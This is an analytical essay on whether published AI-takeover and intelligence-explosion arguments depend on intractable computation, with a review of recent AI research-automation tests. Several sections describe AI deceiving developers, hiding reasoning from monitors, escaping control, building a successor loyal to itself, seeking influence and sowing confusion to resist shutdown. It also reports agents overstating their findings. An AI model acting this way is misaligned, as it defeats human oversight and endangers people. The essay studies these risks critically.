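*Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his account of a possible AI takeover. Researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It then becomes the main contributor to its own improvement, which leads to an intelligence explosion. Next it secretly makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes human control. Finally it carries out the plan openly.

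Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might use: improving AI, long-term strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. An AI has one of these only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, which is a much higher standard than beating the best person.

On tasks where no known method beats exhaustive search, an AI would find it very difficult to get far ahead of everyone else, because even ten times as much computing power as everyone else combined would bring only a small lead. It would need a better method, which others might copy once they saw it. But hacking, persuasion and earning money mostly don't consist of such tasks, and neither does improving AI, as far as anyone can tell. Finding the best settings for a neural network is NP-hard in general, yet developers have kept training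 better networks without finding the best one.

The argument from strategy is more doubtful, and it depends on what a "robust" plan means. If the plan has to succeed whatever people do, the AI must prepare for every sequence of responses. With three possible responses at each of 50 steps, there are about $7 \times 10^{23}$ sequences. Deciding whether an unbeatable plan exists is, in general, at least as hard as every problem in NP. A takeover that required solving this problem would fail under the hardness assumption. But a plan can be robust in the ordinary sense that it leaves room for surprises, and an AI could make such a plan without examining every sequence.

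The assumption that superintelligence cannot solve NP-hard problems weakens Bostrom's argument but does not refute it. It most weakens the versions in which the AI foresees events years ahead or quickly invents something like nanotechnology. The argument also requires one AI to get far ahead of every other AI and to hide its aims from the people who built it until they can no longer stop it.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's general argument

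Yudkowsky and Soares have a more general argument that doesn't depend on nanotechnology. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is an introduction to it that they wrote with others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separately from their book. Its main claims about the danger are that AI's abilities won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. It also claims that sufficiently aggressive government action could prevent this.

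Only the first and fourth claims are about ability. The hardness assumption limits what any machine can do, but it gives no reason to expect that limit to be near the human level. In support of the first claim, Bensinger and colleagues point out that within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Progress looks less dramatic in forecasting, where AI had only roughly matched the best people by the summer of 2026. How far AI can surpass people probably varies between tasks, and the argument works only if AI surpasses them in enough of the tasks that decide a conflict.

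The book illustrates the fourth claim with the story of an AI called Sable. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an explanation of how a video adapted the story, Sable starts out working on a large set of mathematical problems, and a pandemic later spreads around the world in several waves. Sable also reasons in raw numbers instead of words, which would make it harder to monitor. Natural diseases have caused pandemics many times, so the hardness assumption does not rule one out. An AI might still need people to do laboratory work.

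According to a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, its thesis depends on three questions they don't settle: how hard it is to get an AI to want what its developers intend (alignment), whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. The assumption that superintelligence cannot solve NP-hard problems bears mainly on the second question. It does little to weaken the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but it weakens the claim that one would get past any obstacle, because a good cipher or a verified barrier might hold. People would benefit only if they put such obstacles everywhere that matters and kept them there.

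### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a much more detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. One of its systems, Agent-4, develops its own aims, and the company's researchers find evidence of this. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and in one of the story's two endings, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

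In AI 2027, Agent-5 gains power by being useful. It advises officials, trades favours and cites the race with China to argue for its own wider use. It avoids an open coup while people could probably still switch it off. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than "a typical corporate lobbyist". By the end of 2028, new factories it directs are making a million robots a month. In the summary on the AI 2027 website, once there are enough robots to replace people, the AI releases a biological weapon that kills everyone. According to the summary, getting itself deployed widely was "not very difficult" for the AI, because people wanted to deploy it anyway.

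The hardest computation in this story is probably designing Agent-5. Agent-4 has to give its successor the right goals, the same problem OpenBrain failed to solve with Agent-4. Agent-4 succeeds by working out how its own neural network functions and rewriting much of it as readable code. Since checking certain properties of neural networks is NP-complete, Agent-4 couldn't rely on a method that works for every network. It only has to understand its own, which may have enough structure to make this feasible, but nobody knows whether it does.

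If Agent-4 failed, Agent-5 might have goals that Agent-4 didn't want. That alone wouldn't make people safer, because Agent-5 might still not care about them. People would benefit only if Agent-4 anticipated the problem and decided not to build a successor, as its developers could have decided not to build Agent-4.

The robots don't have to work the first time, because factories can test and improve them openly with human help. The schedule in *AI 2027* could easily be too fast, since construction and testing take time, but a slower build-up would still lead to a takeover if people kept trusting Agent-5. The story therefore depends much less on any feat of computation than on people's decisions to keep using an AI they have reason to distrust, and then to give it access to the government, the armed forces and industry.

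### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that his estimate for the next year alone was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. These figures are one expert's judgement, and he did not derive them from a formal model.

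*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's takeover scenario. In this scenario, a large group of AI agents working inside a company takes control of the company and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies then take over the systems that run the internet and overthrow the US government. This resembles the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but on a vastly larger scale.

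Finding software flaws and running more copies of an AI agent don't require a general method for solving NP-hard problems. But billions of copies would need far more computers than any one company has, so the agents would have to seize or rent computers around the world, or run on much less computing power.

Christiano also expects a hostile AI to recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government tried to shut it down, people might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government or a technology company was abusing AI. Gibbs quotes him as saying "an AI system can create confusion about what is happening". Creating confusion is probably easier than winning people over, because the AI would only have to keep them from agreeing on a response. The persuasion experiments measured changes in opinions and donations, so they didn't test this directly.

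For the scenario to happen within a year, AI would also have to improve extremely quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano's main short-term worry is that developers are automating AI research. Christiano thinks weak security at AI companies adds to the danger. If a rival country could steal a powerful system, the company that built it would find it harder to slow down, even after seeing signs that it was losing control of the system.

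### Failures that nobody plans

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two slower ways of losing control. The first arises because trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. If an AI has to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, it can try many approaches and see which work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would make society better is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the AI has succeeded.

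Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between what people measure and what they want. Police forces might use it to reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints, and companies might use it to raise profits by manipulating customers. People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. But eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct, and they would lose their influence over the future, perhaps while getting richer.

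Christiano's argument fits well with complexity theory because easily measured goals loosely resemble problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. An AI that could solve every such problem would enormously widen the gap he describes between progress on easily measured goals and progress on others. The hardness assumption rules out such an AI, but his argument requires only that trial and error improve results faster on easily measured goals, and that people keep rewarding the measurements after these stop reflecting what they want.

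In Christiano's second failure, training produces some AIs that seek influence for themselves. They do well in training because performing well helps them gain influence. If people give more power to the AIs that seem trustworthy, they also reward influence-seekers for seeming trustworthy. As long as society works normally, these AIs have good reason to cooperate. But a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could cause some automated systems to fail, and those failures could disrupt others. Eventually, influence-seeking AIs could have more to gain by taking what they can than by cooperating.

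Each influence-seeking AI would need to recognise when cooperation had stopped being worthwhile, which is a judgement about the present. It wouldn't have to plan years in advance or even communicate with the others. People would face a harder task, because they would have to tell the influence-seekers from the trustworthy AIs beforehand. The second failure Christiano describes depends much more on how often training would produce influence-seekers than on any computational ability, and he says he doesn't know how often that would happen.

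### Handing over control because AI is useful

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever sought power. Economies and governments depend on people, which is partly why they serve people reasonably well. Workers have received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy. If AI did the work instead, workers would lose their wages and their power to strike. A government that raised most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

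Competition would push everyone toward less human oversight of AI, because a company that insisted on careful oversight could lose business to one that let AI make decisions faster. Companies could then use their growing wealth to influence laws and culture, making it harder for people to resist.

People might not feel poor at first. If the economy grew twentyfold while workers' share fell from 60 to 6 per cent, their income would double, but they would have far less influence over what the economy produced. In a more extreme case described by Kulveit and colleagues, AIs outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

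The hardness assumption has almost no effect on the argument that AI could take over by replacing human workers. AI needs only to do people's work better or more cheaply than they do. Human brains are physical systems that already do this work, so no limit that applies to all physical systems can rule it out. Some jobs contain NP-hard problems, such as scheduling flights, but people get by with imperfect solutions and AI can do the same.

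The argument's economic and political claims are less secure. People could protect themselves by owning shares in AI companies, taxing them or reserving some decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies would have the motive and the money to weaken these protections. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could fail if, for instance, mass unemployment led to unrest that stopped investment in AI, though the unrest would have to come before people had lost the power to change course.

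### The arguments compared

In this table, "stands" means that the argument doesn't depend on an intractable computation. It doesn't mean that the argument is correct.

| Argument | Abilities the AI needs | Whether they are tractable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unbeatable plan computed in advance | Preparing for every sequence of human responses | Not in general | Fails |
| Nanotechnology with almost no testing | Predicting how many new parts will behave together | Only for predictable parts | Weakened |
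| Bostrom's four stages | Self-improvement, hacking, influence and earning money | Yes, if good results are enough | Weakened |
| | Long-range strategy and radical inventions | Only in part; missing information and slow tests also limit them | |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's general argument | Outdoing people in the tasks that decide a conflict | Probably, though some obstacles might hold | Stands, but not as a near-certainty |
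| *AI 2027* | Research, lobbying and engineering with tests | Yes | Stands |
| | Giving a successor the right goals | Unknown, but people could lose control without it | |
| Karnofsky's argument from numbers | Human-level work by many copies | Yes | Stands |
| Christiano's 2026 warning | Hacking, copying, recruiting allies and creating confusion | Yes, though strong ciphers could block some routes | Stands |
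| *What failure looks like* | Trial and error on easily measured goals, and seeming trustworthy | Yes | Stands |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Doing people's work better or more cheaply | Yes | Stands |

### Whether tractable steps add up to a workable plan

Even if every step is tractable, the plan as a whole may be too uncertain to carry out. Barak and Edelman say a takeover might involve steps such as setting up many companies to raise money, running successful political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. Each step changes how people react to the next. If ten such steps each have a 70 per cent chance of success, and the AI gets one attempt at each, the whole plan has about a 3 per cent chance of success.

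The usual reply is that an AI can revise its plan as it goes. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gives its successor a broad goal and leaves the details "to be figured out along the way". An AI that works like this has to choose a good next step, which is far less work than preparing for every possible future. If a plan has ten steps and each approach to a step has an independent 70 per cent chance of working, the AI has a 3 per cent chance of completing the plan with one approach per step and a 76 per cent chance if it can try up to three.

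But the AI can try again only if its failure doesn't end the plan. If each failure has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the AI and ending the plan, the overall chance of success falls to 54 per cent. If half of all failures end the plan, it falls to 14 per cent. Revision therefore helps most when failures don't arouse suspicion. A lobbyist who loses a vote can come back next year, but people who discover an AI building a secret laboratory will probably try to shut it down.

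A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. That puts too much of the burden of proof on them, because the AI also has to tell a working strategy from the many that only look promising, or be able to recover when it chooses wrongly.

The objection about uncertain plans is therefore strongest against a closely monitored AI plotting in secret. It is weaker against the AI in *AI 2027* because most of its actions are legal and welcome. It has little force against gradual disempowerment, where companies and governments each make decisions that suit them and nobody has to foresee the result.

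Christiano concedes that any precise account of a catastrophe is "highly unlikely" to come true. The overall risk could still be high, because there may be many possible accounts. A hundred scenarios with a half per cent chance each would give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if no two could happen together. But nobody has a reliable way to count the scenarios or estimate their chances, which is one reason well-informed people disagree so widely about the risk.

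## Which takeoff arguments depend on intractable computation

Christiano's warning of a takeover within a few years assumes that AI will keep improving very quickly. Whether AI can do this depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last and how long each one takes. The assumption that superintelligence cannot solve NP-hard problems affects both somewhat, but much less than critics of fast takeoff have suggested.

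### Naam's model of diminishing returns

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes two posts from 2014 in which Ramez Naam argued that AI would not become godlike almost instantly. He supposed that designing a mind of intelligence $I$ takes work proportional to $I^2$. On that assumption, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

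Naam got that figure by dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ when he should have multiplied, a mistake he later acknowledged in the comments under his post. If an AI can do twice as much work as its builders, it can complete a design that takes twice as much work, so its successor will be $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the AI itself.

His second post used a reader's spreadsheet to follow the process over many rounds. It defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research, and assumed that a team at level 1 could build an AI at level 2. If every round takes the same time and uses the same hardware, each level follows from the one before:

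$$I_{n+1} = 2\sqrt{I_n}.$$

The levels are 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on, approaching 4, so progress does level off, but at four times the original team's ability.

That ceiling depends on two assumptions that are easy to change: each designer starts from scratch, and the hardware stays the same. If designers can build on earlier work, they only have to do the extra work that the new design requires over the old one, and the ceiling disappears. Naam noted that the chart also left out new hardware that would become available anyway. Ten times as much hardware would raise the ceiling from 4 to 40, and hardware that doubled every round would remove it. The table shows the levels in each case.

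| Round | From scratch, fixed hardware | Building on earlier work, fixed hardware | From scratch, hardware doubling each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.16 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 4.41 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 5.72 | 16 |
| Ceiling | 4 | None | None |

In Naam's main example, the work needed to design a mind of intelligence $I$ grows as $I^2$, which is polynomial, so the slowdown doesn't depend on intractability. He also thought the work might grow exponentially, as it does for exact solutions to the travelling salesman problem. If it grew as $e^I$ and each designer started from scratch, the intelligence of successive minds would approach only about 3.15. But the hardness assumption doesn't imply exponential growth, because each designer only has to produce a better mind than the last one, not the best possible mind.

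Branwen replied that Naam had kept the amount of computation fixed, whereas a capable AI could acquire more. Branwen also objected that the consequences could be enormous even if intelligence did not grow forever. They depend on where growth stops, which Branwen expected to be above the human level. Naam's model does not settle how far above. If hardware is fixed and each designer starts from scratch, the ceiling is the square of the first step, so a team that could build an AI only 10 per cent better than itself would start a process that ended at 1.21 times the team's own level.

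Naam was mainly arguing about speed. In Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, he said he was certain smarter-than-human machines were possible in principle, but he thought they were much harder to build and further off than enthusiasts believed.

### What reinvested intelligence buys

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how large the returns are when an AI uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. This is a more general form of the question behind Naam's model.

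Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942, to introduce the problem. The reaction grew because each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. Its intensity doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to control, because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without that delay, the same multiplication factor would have doubled the intensity every tenth of a second. The example separates the return on each cycle from the time the cycle takes, though Yudkowsky did not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

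He then described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, and progress soon stops. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are just large enough to sustain growth, and AI gradually speeds up the world economy. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are much larger and an AI can reinvest them quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to more computers.

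The argument for a fizzle comes closest to relying on the hardness assumption. Its premise is that most interesting tasks need exponentially more computation for each equal gain in performance, so w units of work return only log w. An AI that invests a million units gets back about 13.8, and reinvesting those raises the return by roughly one part in a million.

This is a fair description of exhaustive search, but improving AI doesn't have to work that way. The fizzle scenario also predicted that even very clever AIs would not be worth their cost for most skilled work, which is hard to reconcile with how AI companies now operate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each use more than $7,000 of AI output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

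Yudkowsky's evidence for an explosion is also weak. He argued that human ancestors became much more intelligent without each gain taking evolution exponentially longer, and that people, unlike AIs, have never been able to use their discoveries to make their brains larger or faster. He called his summary of the evolutionary record "incredibly oversimplified". Even a better account would describe how natural selection reached the human level, which may be a poor guide to the resources engineers or AIs would need to go beyond it.

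### Growth without limit

People who expect a fast takeoff may mean that AI's abilities will grow without limit, that they will leap far beyond ours within days, or that years of progress will happen in months. These claims need separate answers.

The usual model of unlimited growth is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r,$$

where A is the AI's ability and k is a constant. If r = 1, ability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, the equation predicts infinite ability by a definite date. The connection with Naam's model is simple. Suppose reaching ability A takes a total of $A^c$ units of research, and an AI does research at a rate proportional to its ability. Then r = 2 − c. Naam's squared cost gives r = 0, which means steady growth. To reach infinity, c must be less than 1, so that twice the ability costs less than twice as much research in total.

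*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this model makes infinite growth look too easy because it treats improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to finish each round of improvement before the next can benefit from it. A finite number of rounds can't produce infinite ability, however large the gains, so the rounds would have to shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time.

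In an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. This doubles their own speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, however, the first five take just under four years, and after that speed doubles once a month. Speed then grows 4,096-fold each year for as long as further doublings are possible, but it never becomes infinite.

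Physical limits on energy, hardware and the time each round of self-improvement takes rule out unlimited growth in intelligence, and few if any researchers expect it. If NP-hard problems remain intractable, an intelligence explosion also could not produce a perfect reasoner, but AI could stop improving well short of perfection and still far surpass people.

### A leap within days

The hardness assumption does more to weaken the argument for a leap within days, because it removes one possible shortcut. If a computer could solve NP-complete problems quickly, it could find the smallest neural network that fits a set of data, and developers could replace much of their trial and error with a single calculation. Under the assumption, no such method works in general, so an AI would have to improve itself mostly as people improve AI now, by trying ideas and keeping the ones that work.

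How long a round of improvement takes depends on the kind of improvement. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a round can take seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for a better way of training it from scratch, and decades for a new generation of chipmaking machines. The paper predicts that the quickest kinds of improvement will run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

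In small training experiments, a round of improvement can be fast, but later rounds may gain less. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI agent that worked for about two days on code for training a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by about 11 per cent. If the agent could repeat that gain every two days, training speed would double in about two weeks. But these 20 were changes that people had overlooked, and the next ones may be harder to find.

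A leap in AI capability within days is still possible if NP-hard problems remain intractable. One discovery might make existing hardware far more useful, or an AI might seize many more computers. Anyone who predicts such a leap has to explain where the gains come from and why they don't require a long training run. If the leap depends on new machines, slow physical tests are a further obstacle.

### Years of progress in months

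AI could advance dangerously fast without either unlimited growth or a sudden leap. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that if AI made research ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the growth curve didn't change. People would have a tenth of the usual time to find out what new systems could do and make them safe.

The claim that AI could speed up AI research barely depends on whether AI can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Human researchers have improved AI for decades without a fast method for these problems, so an AI that did the same work more quickly wouldn't need one either. It might run out of improvements that are easy to find, but human researchers would also run out of them, only later.

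A better objection is that AI can't shorten some steps of research, such as waiting for new chips. If those steps now take up a tenth of each research cycle, research can never become more than ten times faster, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law.

AI progress has probably begun to speed up somewhat. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

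Better algorithms have contributed substantially to the growth in models' abilities, and better software can spread much faster than new chips. This weakens the argument that AI can improve only as fast as companies build data centres. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and Help Net Security names it as a possible limit on the pace of research.

AISI's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, says that AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some research projects, but that people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. How much faster research could get depends on whether AI can take over those decisions.

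### AI as a designer of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most detailed test of AI's research judgement. It tests how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model being tested described each experiment in words, a second AI that was the same in every run carried it out, and the first model then decided what to try next. Each attempt at a task could use one Nvidia H100 for up to 40 hours, spread over at most five days.

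Twenty models attempted eight tasks, such as choosing training data. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding AI and under the same limits. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model that needed 20 hours of computing to match a score that took the expert 40 counted as twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, including their pay. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

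The models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. Both trends can hold because each further gain late in a run takes many hours, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score much sooner without ending far above it. The three-month figure therefore measures how quickly models are learning to save computing time, not how quickly their discoveries are getting better.

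Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. It found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. Most either tuned a known method or combined several. This may reflect the tasks more than AI's abilities, because none of the human experts' submissions contained a new major component either.

Unlike most research, each task also had a clear score that the model could check quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the model because the experts always had the score.

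### AI as an inventor and an independent researcher

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published in a recent paper. The agents' models had never seen the paper, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could choose any approach and ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The agents overstated their findings in their write-ups.

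This is good evidence that those models couldn't reliably match a strong human idea on demand. It is weaker evidence about AI's overall share of progress, because the models were compared with one successful paper, and most human attempts to invent a training technique presumably fail too.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' results as if reviewing for a leading conference. They scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6 overall and rejected both.

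The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the original authors'. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

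Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped run the study, had already argued that AI's effects will be gradual. But the failures were clear enough that these biases probably don't explain them, and most recurred when the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the failures seems to have come from having to solve an NP-hard problem. The agents mainly lacked judgement about when to start again and what would count as a good result. People can learn that judgement, and later models may learn it too.

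### Whether the returns will last

These tests measure models near the level of human researchers, so they can't show what an AI far beyond that level would find. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask how much faster AI would advance if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. They think the existing debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

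Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal measurements into a model of AI progress from the group behind *AI 2027*. The chance that better research judgement alone would make progress keep accelerating rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations. The results depend on the trend continuing, on it also holding for research on a much larger scale, and on AI getting better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at choosing experiments, which TasteVal did not test.

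More precise measurements might not settle the question, though they would help. Suppose reaching ability A takes $A^{0.9}$ units of research. Doubling an AI's ability then multiplies the total research needed by 1.87, and in the continuous model growth explodes. If it takes $A^{1.1}$ units, the factor is 2.14 and growth gradually falls behind an exponential. No existing test can distinguish these two cases, and the true amount of research needed could change as AI improves. Complexity theory doesn't distinguish them either, because both amounts are polynomial in A.
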